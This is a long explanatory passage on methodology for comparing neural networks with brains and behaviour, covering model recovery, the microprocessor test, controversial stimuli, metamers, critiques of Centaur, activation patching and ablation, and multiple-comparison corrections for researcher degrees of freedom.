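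Requiring a model to beat the best of several controls makes the test even stricter. If eight controls are equally good and their scores differ only by independent noise, the highest score will be about 1.4 standard deviations above their average. A model with a real but smaller advantage will therefore usually lose. In this case, though, the strict rule probably didn't change the outcome. Time-shifted activations and random features were among the controls that scored highest most often, and removing any single type of control didn't let a model pass the full set of tests. Only 35 of the 414 comparisons had a positive correlation with the recordings, so there were few apparent matches for the controls to rule out.

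## Checking the method where the answer is known

A null model shows what score a method gives when the claimed property is absent. Researchers also need a positive control, a case where they already know the right answer, to check whether the method detects the property when it is present. Laboratories, for example, try a new virus test on samples that contain the virus. If the test misses those, a negative result from a patient means little. For claims about networks and brains, the known case can be a simulation, a network whose design is public or even a computer chip.

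### Model recovery

Model recovery means simulating data from a known model and checking whether the method identifies that model. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* recommends it for any comparison of psychological models. The researcher starts with one candidate, model A, and gives it parameter values like those that fit real people, because two models may behave differently at some settings and identically at others. The researcher then uses model A to simulate as many choices as the real experiment collected, with as much randomness as people show. Next, the researcher fits all the candidates, including A, to the simulated choices and notes which fits best. After repeating this many times, the researcher does the same with data simulated from each of the other candidates.

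Suppose a researcher does this for three models of the two-step task, with 100 simulated players for each. The results might look like this:

| Model that generated the data | Habit fits best | Planning fits best | Mixture fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Planning | 5 | 70 | 25 |
| Mixture of both | 30 | 10 | 60 |

The rows show how often the method identifies the true model. It does so for 90% of the habitual players, 60% of the mixed ones and 73% of all 300, compared with 33% for guessing. The columns matter more for real data, because the researcher knows which model fit best and wants to know which one produced the data. Habit fit best for 125 players and was the true model for 90 of them (72%). Planning is harder to detect than habit, but it was the true model for 70 of the 82 players it fit best (85%).

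Those figures assume that the three kinds of player are equally common. Suppose instead that 80% of people mix the strategies and 10% use each one alone. The probability that an apparently habitual player really is habitual is then

(0.1 × 0.90) ÷ (0.1 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.30) ≈ 0.27

Almost three quarters of the "habitual" players would be something else, although the method detects true habit 90% of the time.

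### Neuroscience on a microchip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried neuroscientists' standard methods on the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer. They had a simulation of all 3,510 of its transistors, so they could record the activity of every transistor and disable any of them. They treated starting up three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the chip's "behaviours". Engineers know exactly how such a chip works. It reads an instruction, decodes it, performs a simple operation on stored numbers and moves on to the next.

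Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn. This made no difference for 1,565 transistors, stopped all three games for 1,560, and stopped only one or two games for the other 385. Those 385 do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, that happened to matter for one game and not another, so it would be misleading to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors". Some transistors also seemed tuned to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, much as neurons seem tuned to a stimulus, but the ones the researchers examined had no direct role in setting brightness.

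Other methods produced some correct results. One tested whether activity in one part of the chip helped to predict later activity in another. It correctly showed that the chip's registers, which store numbers, influence its accumulator, which holds results. But in Pitfall it missed the influence in the opposite direction, and in Donkey Kong it found communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. When Jonas and Kording summarised the activity of all the transistors as six patterns, some patterns closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. These signals are real but reveal little about how the chip processes information. A researcher who didn't already know the design couldn't have told the true findings from the false ones.

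Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too freely from a chip to a brain. In some ways the chip should be easier to understand, since it has one type of transistor and no randomness. But starting a game uses many functions at once, and they think disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Some of the failure therefore comes from the choice of task. Neuroscientists have the same difficulty, because few tasks use only one function of the brain.

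### Identifying a network's architecture

*System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) notes that networks with very different designs got nearly the same Brain-Score results on three of the four visual areas, with a standard deviation below 0.03. Either the networks were equally good models of the brain, or the scores didn't capture the differences between them. To find out which, the researchers used a known network in place of the brain.

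The researchers used six image-recognition networks. Three were convolutional networks, which combine small neighbouring patches of an image. The others were a recurrent network called CORnet-S, which has feedback connections, a transformer, which can relate distant patches directly, and a network of another design called a "mixer". Each network in turn stood in for the brain, and all six designs were tested on how well they matched it. The candidate that should match was usually a network of the same design trained from different random starting weights. Because neuroscientists can't record every neuron, the researchers sampled only 3,000 units from each layer. They added no noise.

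With ridge regression, the right design had the highest median score for most layers, but a wrong design scored highest for several layers of three of the networks. One of these was ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, yet the recurrent CORnet-S was sometimes its best match. A neuroscientist would have wrongly concluded that this "brain" was recurrent. Han and colleagues note that earlier researchers had argued for recurrence in the real visual system partly because recurrent networks predicted it better. CKA ranked the right design first in every test, though some wrong designs scored nearly as high.

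No candidate is an exact copy of the brain, and researchers hope to answer broader questions, such as whether the brain works more like a convolutional network or a transformer. Han and colleagues therefore excluded the true design from the candidates and compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 transformers. Of the 54 layers in the three target networks, 15 showed no significant difference between the two types with CKA, and 10 showed none with regression. Individual networks varied so much that a study with only one or two of each type could easily have favoured the wrong type.

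The choice of images mattered too. Han and colleagues measured how far the right design stood out with

(s − r) ÷ (s + r)

where s is its score and r is the average score of the wrong designs. Scores of 0.8 and 0.6 give about 0.14. Realistic images gave higher values than textures and noise, even for early layers, although Brain-Score tested the corresponding brain areas with textures and noise. However, the texture set had only 135 images and the others had at least 3,000, which may explain part of the difference.

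They also found that AlexNet predicted real brain recordings at least as well as it predicted another AlexNet trained from a different starting point. Hardly anyone thinks the brain is built like AlexNet, so a network with the wrong design can evidently score as well as one with the right design.

A later test suggests that regression is weak here because it is so flexible. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, compared 35 vision networks to check whether members of the same family looked more alike than members of different families. They measured the separation by dividing the difference between the average similarities within and between families by the typical spread. The result was 3.95 for RSA, 3.59 for a method that pairs up individual units, 3.03 for one that can rotate a whole layer, and 2.02 for linear prediction, the least restricted of the four.

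Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed families should differ. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) reports a similar ranking but suggests that different families may contain much the same linearly readable information. If so, linear prediction measures something the families share, and the only mistake is using it to tell designs apart.

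### More data and more flexible fitting

Noise makes recovery harder. In *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025), Avitan and Golan set the noise level to match that in a very large set of human judgments. People saw three photographs at a time, from a set of 1,854, and picked the odd one out. A given person's answer matched the most common answer among the others who saw the same three photographs only 67.8% of the time.

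The researchers took 20 vision networks and fitted each one to about 4.5 million of these judgments by reweighting and mixing the units in its last layer. If S is the resulting similarity between two pictures, the probability that the network picks picture a from a, b and c is

exp(S_bc ÷ T) ÷ [exp(S_ab ÷ T) + exp(S_ac ÷ T) + exp(S_bc ÷ T)]

T sets the amount of noise. If a dog and a wolf have a similarity of 2, and a spoon has a similarity of 0 with each, the network picks the spoon 79% of the time when T is 1 and 58% when T is 2. Avitan and Golan chose T so that each network's answers varied as much as people's do.

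Each of the 20 networks then generated judgments in turn. The researchers fitted new weights for all 20 to those judgments and tested how well each network predicted judgments about new pictures. They ran 600 simulations for each amount of data. Guessing would identify the network that generated the judgments 5% of the time. With a few thousand judgments for fitting, that network predicted best less than 20% of the time. With 100,000, a typical size for a small experiment of this kind, it predicted best less than half the time, and even with 4.2 million it did so less than 80% of the time. Adding ten more candidates lowered the best figure to about 70%. With that larger set, the network that predicted best was of the right broad type, convolutional or transformer, only 70.3% of the time.

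The networks differed in how many weights they could adjust, but equalising this didn't help. The errors were also systematic. A version of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, was often identified as the source of data that another network had generated. The hardest networks to identify tended to be those whose geometry had changed most during fitting. Fitting pulled all the networks towards the human arrangement of the pictures, which removed much of what distinguished them.

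Less flexible fitting made the true network easier to identify but predicted human judgments less well. Without any fitting, a transformer called ViT-L/16 predicted 53.7% of the real human judgments and CLIP predicted 47.8%. With the most flexible fitting, ViT-L/16 reached 59.3% and CLIP reached 59.6%, so the two were nearly tied. Researchers who chose the method that best predicted human judgments would therefore choose the one that is worst at telling networks apart.

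*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) proposes using comparisons between animals to limit how flexible a mapping can be. Researchers would find the least flexible kind of mapping that still accurately predicts one animal's responses from another's in the same brain area. They would then use that kind of mapping between a network and the brain, testing it in both directions. If an accurate match requires a more flexible mapping, the network isn't responding like a typical member of the species.

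### Networks that compute known features

Researchers can also build networks to compute known features, then check whether similarity measures reveal which networks compute the same ones. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) gave small networks lists of 32 zeros and ones and trained them to report two features. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks learned to report both perfectly, even for new lists.

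The layer just before the answer nevertheless represented the two features very unequally. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up for neuroscientists, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard feature about 5%. The network still used both features. When the researchers shifted the activations along one feature's direction, the network's answer about that feature flipped and its answer about the other stayed the same.

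Part of the imbalance came from the order of learning, since networks learn easy features sooner and features learned sooner take up more variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The rest seems to arise because a network can compute a hard feature in more ways. For example, it can tell whether exactly one of two entries is 1 by checking for "at least one, but not both" or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods leave different patterns in the activations.

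Some arithmetic shows what this does to RSA. Suppose a layer represents only these two features, in separate directions, and the easy one has ten times the variance. The squared distance between two stimuli is then proportional to 10 if they differ on the easy feature, plus 1 if they differ on the hard one. Over many stimuli, these distances correlate with those of a network that represents only the easy feature at

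10 ÷ √(10² + 1²) ≈ 0.995

and with those of a network that represents only the hard feature at 1 ÷ √101, or about 0.10. RSA would make the network look as if it computed only the easy feature.

Lampinen and colleagues found errors like this in trained networks. Two networks that both computed hard features could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones. A distance measure that ignores overall response strength gave similar results. Researchers can't correct for the bias by assuming that simple features always dominate, because some combinations of training methods slightly favoured the hard feature. In one image experiment, a common type of network represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn.

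Nobody knows how far brains have similar biases, but if they do, using one person's brain to set the ceiling for predicting another's could be misleading. Two people might compute the same complex feature in incompatible ways, so neither brain's response would predict that part of the other's, and a network could reach the ceiling by matching only the simpler features. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* recommends also reporting which dimensions of a brain's response a network predicts. It identifies which dimensions are reproducible by measuring the same brain repeatedly, so they can include some that other brains fail to predict, though noise could still hide the faintest ones.

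### What a failed test means for published comparisons

If a method fails a recovery test, the winner of a published comparison may still be the best model, but its win is weak evidence for that. CLIP had the highest score on the real human judgments after the most flexible fitting, but it also tended to win when other networks had generated the data. Its narrow lead gives little reason to think people represent objects as CLIP does. Conclusions about the brain's design are most vulnerable when they rest on small differences in score. A large advantage of trained over untrained networks is much safer, because it doesn't depend on telling similar candidates apart.

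Simulations differ from real experiments, as defenders of published comparisons can point out, but some of the differences make simulations easier. Han and colleagues had no noise and 3,000 units per layer, while a typical set of recordings from the visual cortex has perhaps 400 neurons. In their main test, the right design was also among the candidates. A method that fails under those conditions will probably do worse with a brain.

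Other differences could make simulations harder. Avitan and Golan's networks had all been fitted to the same human judgments before they generated any data, so they may have been more alike than the rival theories researchers want to compare. An odd-one-out judgment also has only three possible answers, whereas a brain scan records thousands of voxels. Avitan and Golan say their results can't show how severe the problem is for brain data. RSA, for instance, did well on Schütt and colleagues' simulated brain scans.

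The best approach is to run the recovery test with the same candidate models, stimuli, amount of data and noise as the real comparison. Researchers can do this for old studies without collecting new data. They should also repeat the test with the true model left out of the candidates, as Han and colleagues did, and check whether the winning model at least shares the property the claim is about.

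## Testing by changing the input or the network

Suppose two networks give the same label to 95% of ordinary photographs. If a researcher tests them on 1,000 photographs, only about 50 can show which network labels pictures more like people do, because the other 950 affect both scores equally. The researcher would learn about as much from just 50 pictures made so that the networks disagree on each one.

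A unit may be active whenever a network plans because the network uses it for planning, or because it responds to the word "planet", which happens to appear in every planning problem. The correlation fits both explanations, but a researcher can test them by changing the word without changing the problem, or by silencing the unit and checking whether the network can still plan.

### Pictures and sounds made to expose differences

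Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, made pictures on which networks disagree. For handwritten digits, the procedure starts with random noise and two networks, A and B. A program changes the pixels a little at a time to increase

min{p_A(3), 1 − p_A(7), p_B(7), 1 − p_B(3)}

where p_A(3) is the probability network A gives to the picture showing a 3. The networks judged each digit separately, so their probabilities didn't have to add up to 1. Because the formula takes the smallest of the four numbers, a picture scores highly only if A is confident that it shows a 3 and not a 7, and B is confident of the opposite. If the four numbers are 0.9, 0.95, 0.6 and 0.8, the score is 0.6, and it can't rise until B becomes surer of the 7.

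The researchers then asked people what they saw. B failed to predict their judgment if they saw a 3, A failed if they saw a 7, and both failed if they saw neither. Networks that had learned what each kind of digit looks like predicted people's judgments better than networks that had learned only to attach labels, though none predicted them fully. Many of these pictures look strange, so some failures may come from the networks' lack of experience with such images, although people had no experience with them either.

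Metamers test a single network. In colour vision, metamers are lights that look identical but have different mixtures of wavelengths. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made the equivalent for networks of vision and hearing. They recorded one layer's activations for a natural image or sound, then adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same activations. The later layers receive only that layer's output, so they respond to both inputs in nearly the same way. If the network ignored the same differences as people, people would recognise the adjusted noise too.

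People often couldn't recognise metamers from late layers at all. Changes to the networks made the metamers easier for people to recognise, but still not as recognisable as they were to the networks. Other networks also tended to fail on the metamers people couldn't recognise, which suggests that each network is insensitive to some differences that other networks detect. A network's score on standard brain benchmarks had little to do with how recognisable its metamers were, so those benchmarks wouldn't have revealed the problem.

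A researcher with a particular rival explanation in mind can design the stimuli by hand. In the experiment where objects keep their parts but the parts swap positions, for example, the parts and their arrangement both predict an object's category during training, so only the swap could show that the networks had relied on the parts. Further training might make a network give the human answers, but Mayo points out in *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* that this alone wouldn't show that the network tracks what people track.

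Bowers thinks such experiments are still hard to publish. In a comment on Mayo's post, he reports three rejections from machine-learning conferences for a toolkit for running psychological experiments on vision networks. One reviewer complained that the results didn't show how to improve the networks. He sees some progress, including a Brain-Score competition for tests that make models fail.

### Who did what to whom

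Reordering a sentence's words is a simple way to change its meaning while keeping its vocabulary. "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "the director brought the cameraman to the equipment" describe different events with the same words. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025), in *When word order matters*, wrote 108 sentences in six groups of 18. They built each group from one base sentence by adding words, replacing words or swapping roles. The sentences form 5,778 pairs. In 918 of these, both sentences come from the same group and share much of their vocabulary.

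Thirty people read the sentences in a scanner. The researchers used RSA to compare the readers' brain responses with four ways of representing a sentence. The first averages the embeddings of the sentence's words and ignores their order. The second averages the results from five transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. The third is a graph of the concepts in the sentence and the relations between them. The fourth is a hybrid that keeps separate word embeddings for each role, such as the person acting and the thing acted on.

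Across all 5,778 pairs, every approach correlated positively with activity in the brain's language regions, and the transformers did no better than the word average. The results differed for pairs within groups. The table also shows how well each approach matched the similarity ratings of 502 other people.

| Representation | Correlation with brain responses | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
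| Word average | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graph | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Hybrid | 0.070 | 0.698 |

The word average has a negative correlation because it is almost identical for sentences with swapped roles, while the brain responses to them were comparatively different. Transformers also represented these sentences as too similar, but to a lesser degree. A study that used only ordinary sentences, which mostly differ in vocabulary, would not have shown this.

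The researchers predicted the order of the word average, the transformers and the hybrid before they saw the data. But *Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026) reports that they relaxed one rule by lowering the pass mark on the attention checks from 75% to 70%, which added one participant.

A more serious problem is that people's own ratings had a correlation of about zero with the brain responses on the within-group pairs. If those responses mainly reflected meaning as people judge it, the ratings should have matched them better than the hybrid did, so something else must be affecting the scans. Sentence length was one influence, since pairs of long sentences produced similar responses whatever their meaning. The graph also fit best in the visual cortex, where we wouldn't expect to find a sentence's meaning. The four approaches kept much the same order when the researchers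 controlled for length and visual cortex responses, but the brain correlations are small enough to need replication.

Fodor and colleagues claim only that transformers don't combine information about who did what into a sentence representation like the brain's. Language models may still be able to tell who did what. The hybrid relied on GPT-4 to label the roles, and when the researchers asked GPT-4 to rate the sentence pairs directly, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838, higher than any result in the table. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) similarly found that in four language models, the overall similarity of two sentences depended more on their syntax than on who did what to whom, although some of the models' components tracked the roles well.

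### Centaur outside its usual conditions

Centaur, a language model trained on 160 psychological experiments, shows how prediction and manipulation can lead to different conclusions. Binz and colleagues scored each model by the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice a person made. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58 and the specialised psychological models 0.56. Taking e^(−score) gives typical probabilities of 0.64, 0.56 and 0.57.

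The researchers also tested Centaur on changed inputs. It had seen the two-step task only with spaceships, but it still predicted people's choices when magic carpets replaced the spaceships, scoring 0.51 against 0.61 for a specialised model. It also predicted choices in a game with three options after training on similar games with two, and it beat the original Llama on logical reasoning, which was not in its training. These results make simple memorisation an unlikely explanation.

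However, Centaur's input for each of these predictions included the person's earlier choices, which can make the next choice easy to predict. Suppose someone picks option 1 for 55 rounds of a game and option 2 for the remaining 45. A rule that predicts the same choice as last time would be right for 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if that rule played the game by itself, starting with option 1, it would pick option 1 in every round.

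In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) let Centaur play on its own, feeding its choices back to it. In one game, option 1 paid out 80% of the time for 50 rounds and then only 20%, while option 2 did the reverse. Centaur was slow to switch and in some runs never did. The original Llama switched more clearly, although it was worse at predicting choices. The comparison data for this game came from a psychological model, so the finding is only indirectly about people.

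The other two games used human data. In a card-sorting test that was not part of its training, Centaur kept following old rules and abandoned correct ones much more often than people do. In the "horizon task", people explore more when they have more choices left. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur didn't reproduce this pattern, whereas Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration and a similar average reward (54.1 for Centaur and 52.8 for people). Namazova and colleagues measured the share of good choices as a game went on, while Binz and colleagues measured total reward and an estimated preference for the less familiar option. A player could match people on Binz's measures but not on Namazova's.

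Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, changed the experiments more drastically. In a short-term memory test, where people can repeat about seven digits, Centaur often recalled 256 correctly. In a reaction-time test, it answered accurately and gave its time as one millisecond, or any other time the researchers requested. They argue that the model lacks the most basic limits of human cognition, and that even a model with those limits wouldn't necessarily explain anything.

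According to Bowers, *Nature* declined to publish the critique. The editor wrote that Centaur's creators had acknowledged the model was not a theory, "nor should it be expected to replicate in extreme situations". *eLife* objected that the criticism depended on a result that might change with different training.

The digit result is strong evidence against Centaur as a model of human memory. The digits stay in its input while it answers, so the task is closer to copying from a page than to remembering, and nothing in its design imposes a limit near seven. Repeating digits is also a very common psychology test, so "extreme situations" is a poor description of it. The reaction times are weaker evidence. Binz and colleagues estimated times from Centaur's uncertainty about each choice, rather than asking it to state a time, and those estimates tracked people's response times better than estimates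 from the specialised models did. Centaur's "1 ms" answers don't bear on the link between its uncertainty and people's response times.

Liu and Ding tested Centaur by changing its instructions. According to Live Science, when they told it to choose option A, it kept giving the answers that would have been correct in the original task. When they removed the task description, Centaur still predicted choices better than the specialised models on two of four tasks, so a good score on those two evidently didn't depend on the description.

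### Removing and swapping activity

None of these tests changes Centaur's internals. To find out what a network uses, researchers change its activations while it runs. The two main methods are ablation and patching, and researchers have also used both to gather evidence for a global workspace in language models.

Ablation removes part of a network's activity to see which abilities suffer. Suppose a researcher thinks that one direction in a layer represents which ship usually reaches the better planet. A direction is a list of numbers v, one for each unit, scaled to have a length of 1. The researcher runs the network up to that layer, takes its activations h, removes whatever lies along v, and lets the later layers continue from the result:

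h′ = h − (h·v)v

With two units, h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the part along v is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2v from h leaves (0.8, −0.6). The network may never produce this pattern normally, and the later layers might make mistakes for that reason alone. Many researchers therefore set the part along v to its average over many inputs instead of zero.

Patching replaces activity instead of removing it. The researcher writes two versions of the game that differ only in which ship usually reaches the better planet. After running the second version and storing the activations at one place in the network, the researcher reruns the first version with the stored activations put in at that place. Suppose the network picks ship 1 with probability 0.8 in the first version and 0.2 in the second, and the patch brings 0.8 down to 0.35. The patch has then reproduced

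(0.8 − 0.35) ÷ (0.8 − 0.2) = 75%

of the difference between the versions.

Either result needs a comparison direction, and a random one is usually too weak a comparison. In a layer with 4,000 units, a random direction contains on average 1/4,000 of the variance. A direction the researcher found by looking for planets might contain 5%, or 200 times as much, so removing it could do more damage whatever it represents. A fairer comparison is to remove a direction that has equal variance but is irrelevant under the theory, such as one for the colour of the ships. For patching, the comparison should change the activations by the same amount.

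The researcher also needs a second task that the ablation should not affect, such as recalling the network's last choice. Suppose ablation cuts the share of well-planned choices from 90% to 60%. If recall accuracy also falls, from 90% to 62%, the ablation has probably caused general damage. If recall stays at 90%, the damage looks specific to planning. The two tasks should be about equally difficult, since general damage may lower performance on a hard task but not on an easy one.

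Ablating part of a network is not a conclusive test of what that part does, whether or not the ablation has an effect. The "Donkey Kong transistors" in Jonas and Kording's microchip would have passed this test, although they had no special connection with that game. An ablation with no effect can also mislead, because another part of the network may do the same job.

### Training a model not to predict the brain

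Merlin and Toneva changed whole networks by training language models to lose the information that predicts brain scans. They gave each model a second output that predicted the scans. Training adjusted that output's own weights to improve its predictions, but reversed the sign of the corrections before passing them to the rest of the model, so the model's other weights changed to make the scans harder to predict.

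The researchers trained probes on the models' activations to see what else the models had lost, testing syntax, meaning, word forms, reasoning and discourse. The overall loss compared with the shuffled controls was uneven. BERT trained with the *Harry Potter* scans was significantly worse than its control in all five areas. But on average across all the models and both sets of scans, no single area differed significantly from the controls after correction for multiple tests.

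For GPT-2, the overall loss just missed significance with the *Harry Potter* scans (p = 0.055). With the other scans, from six people reading radio stories, the loss was inconsistent, and the training had also removed less of the information that predicts brain activity. The researchers then did the reverse and trained models to predict the scans better. These models beat the controls in every combination of model and scans, and beat the original models in most.

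The researchers conclude that alignment with the brain is crucial for strong performance on language tasks. Their experiment is much better evidence for a link than a correlation between brain scores and language scores would be, but there is a simpler explanation for the result. The brain's response to a sentence depends partly on its words and grammar, so removing everything that predicts the response also removes some information about words and grammar. Probes for those things will then do worse, even if resembling a brain doesn't help the model.

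The shuffled control doesn't rule this out. It accounts for damage from the training procedure, but shuffled scans have no consistent relation to the text, so the control removed less linguistic information. A closer control would remove an equal amount of information about the text, but only information that doesn't help predict brain activity. The probes are also limited because they measure what a classifier can read from a model's activations, which may differ from how well the model uses language.

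### When an intervention works for the wrong reason

Patching can change a network's answer without showing how the network normally reaches it. For example, a layer might have two units. The first is 1 when ship 1 is better and −1 when ship 2 is better, but it has no effect on later layers. The second is always 0, but setting it to 1 would make the later layers produce the answer "ship 1". The network normally computes its answer by a route that uses neither unit.

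A researcher now patches along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2, from a run where ship 1 is better into a run where ship 2 is:

(−1, 0) + [(1, 0)·v − (−1, 0)·v]v = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second unit has become active, so the network switches to ship 1. This happens because the diagonal joins information that doesn't affect the network's choice to a switch that the network never normally uses. The result could mislead the researcher into thinking they had found where the network stores which ship is better. Patching each unit separately is a useful check, because neither patch would have an effect alone.

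In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that this can happen in real language models, including when they recall facts or work out which person in a sentence receives something. The risk is greatest when a program searches for whichever direction changes the answer most. In a reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because it would also rule out explanations most people would accept. They attributed the examples from real models to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the patches. Both sides still regard patching as useful. A direction found on one set of inputs is more convincing if it also works on very different ones.

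Researchers also use patching to test whole algorithms. They assign each quantity in the algorithm, such as a planet's value, to some part of the network's activations. They then swap that part between two runs and check whether the network gives the answer the algorithm would give after the same swap. If it nearly always does, they conclude that the network carries out the algorithm.

The conclusion depends on how flexible the map is. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted map can make any network fit any algorithm. Roughly, if different inputs produce different activations, a powerful enough map can recover the input from them, calculate the algorithm's answer itself, and set activations that make the network give that answer. In one experiment, their maps matched an algorithm on 100% of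 swaps in language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task.

Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps, which are too simple to do much of the calculation. But a linear map can miss quantities that a network represents nonlinearly, so a failed fit doesn't prove that the algorithm is absent. To check a successful fit, researchers can train the same kind of map on an untrained network and on a rival algorithm. If the habit model fits a network's activations as well as the planning model does, the swaps haven't shown that the network plans.

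## How many analyses could have been run

Even researchers who restrict themselves to linear maps can find a match in many ways, because they also choose the network, layer, brain region and measure. These choices are researcher degrees of freedom, the defensible choices in an analysis that can change its result. Comparing a language model with brain recordings involves at least ten such choices.

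| Choice | Some defensible options |
|---|---|
| Model | Any of several language models of similar ability |
| Checkpoint (a saved stage of training) | The end of training, or the stage that predicts words best |
| Layer | The last layer, the best layer, or an average over all layers |
| Pooling over tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) | The last token, or the average or sum over the sentence |
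| Brain region | One region, several, or every voxel that responds to language |
| Stimuli | All of them, or only those with reliable responses |
| Distance | One minus the correlation, straight-line distance, or crossnobis |
| Similarity measure | RSA, CKA or regression |
| Exclusions | Noisy voxels, inattentive people, or scans with too much head movement |
| Theory | Any of several that predict something about the same data |

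Höfling and colleagues compared 47 networks, with up to 15 layers each, against 19 visual regions on two measures, giving up to 26,790 possible scores. They chose each network's layer with one set of clips and scored it on another, so a layer that did well by chance on the first set could not inflate their results.

A single choice, such as which brain region to study, can reverse a conclusion. Mehta and Bonner focused on high-level visual regions, where networks trained on a few broad categories matched the brain as well as one trained on 1,000. In human early visual areas, training made little difference, and in macaque V1 an untrained network matched best. They report both sets of results, but a study of V1 alone could have concluded that training doesn't help.

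Preprocessing can matter just as much. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a 2023 survey of similarity measures, notes that in models such as BERT a few units often have much larger average activations than the rest. Suppose a model represents one word as (1, 0, 50) and another as (0, 1, 50). Their cosine similarity is 2,500 ÷ 2,501, or almost exactly 1. If the third unit averages 50 over all words and the other two average 0, subtracting each unit's average leaves (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the similarity drops to 0.

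### 1,152 ways to analyse one dataset

Suppose a researcher has one language model with 24 layers and scans of people reading. The researcher considers three similarity measures, four brain regions, two ways of pooling over tokens and two ways of preprocessing the activations:

24 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 1,152 analyses

If the model doesn't match the brain at all, and each analysis has a 5% chance of a false positive, we should expect about 58 of the analyses to be significant. The researcher could run far fewer and still be likely to find one. The chance of at least one false positive, calculated as in the earlier search over 20 layers, is 51% for 14 independent analyses and 71% for 24.

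In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) measured the effect of such choices in ordinary psychology experiments. They simulated 15,000 samples of random numbers and counted how often at least one reasonable analysis was significant at the 5% level. Measuring two related outcomes instead of one raised the rate to 9.5%. Testing 20 people per group, then adding ten more per group if the result wasn't significant, gave 7.7%. Choosing whether and how to control for gender gave 11.7%, and running three conditions with the freedom to drop one gave 12.6%. Combining all four freedoms produced a false positive 60.7% of the time.

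They also showed this with real people. Twenty students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track, then gave their birth dates. After the researchers adjusted for the ages of the students' fathers, the students who had heard the Beatles were almost a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.040). A song can't change anyone's birth date. The statistics were legitimate and truthfully reported, but the researchers had left out the choices that led to the result.

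Simmons and colleagues don't think such results usually come from dishonesty. When several options seem reasonable, people tend to convince themselves that the one that gives a significant result is the right one. In about 30 articles from one journal, the cut-off for excluding a reaction time as too slow ranged from one second to five, and none of these is necessarily wrong. They recommend that researchers list every variable and condition, and report what happens when they put excluded data back or drop a control variable. For a network comparison, that means listing every model, layer, region and measure the researcher tried.

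### Correcting for the search

Analyses of the same data are rarely independent. In the simulation with two outcomes, Simmons and colleagues ran three tests, one on each outcome and one on their average. Three independent tests would have produced a false positive 14.3% of the time, but these produced one only 9.5% of the time because they shared data.

Network comparisons overlap even more. Neighbouring layers contain much the same information, and some measures are almost the same calculation. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* points out that RSA and CKA are formally equivalent once RSA includes a step that subtracts averages. The 1,152 analyses may therefore behave like far fewer independent ones. The expected number of false positives is still 58, but they tend to occur together, so one dataset might produce none and another several hundred. This means a researcher can't treat 200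 significant analyses as 200 separate pieces of evidence.

Dividing 0.05 by the number of tests, as in the salmon example, would give a threshold of about 0.00004, which is too strict here because it ignores the overlap. A permutation test on the maximum score accounts for it. The researcher shuffles the names of the stimuli in the brain data, runs all 1,152 analyses with that same shuffled order, and keeps only the highest score. After 999 shuffles, the researcher counts how many of these scores equal or exceed the highest score from the unshuffled data, and calculates the p-value as in the test against random copies of BERT.

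Regression, RSA and CKA scores have different ranges, so the researcher first converts each score to the number of standard deviations it lies above the average shuffled score for the same analysis. Otherwise the maximum would nearly always come from the measure with the widest spread.

Suppose the best real analysis is 3.1 standard deviations above its shuffled average. Taken alone, it would have a p-value of about 0.001. But if the highest of the 1,152 scores reaches 3.1 in 219 of the 999 shuffles, the corrected p-value is 0.22. If the 1,152 analyses were independent, it would be about 0.67. The correction accounts for the overlap between analyses without anyone having to estimate it, because shuffling the stimuli leaves the relations between layers, regions and measures intact.

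The correction covers only the analyses included in it. If the researcher also tried three other language models and left them out, the p-value will be too low. The shuffling must preserve any slow drift in the recordings, for instance by moving whole passages together. A significant maximum rules out chance, but not a confound such as sentence length.

Researchers routinely search over layers. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* describes taking, for each scanning session, the layer whose RSA score is furthest from zero in either direction, then averaging these scores over sessions. It calls this standard in recent literature. With pure noise, positive and negative scores should cancel in the average, so the procedure shouldn't create a match from nothing. But it can exaggerate a weak match, because noise will often have raised the selected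 layer's score. Choosing the layer on separate images avoids this exaggeration, but a researcher who tries three measures and reports one still needs to account for the other two.

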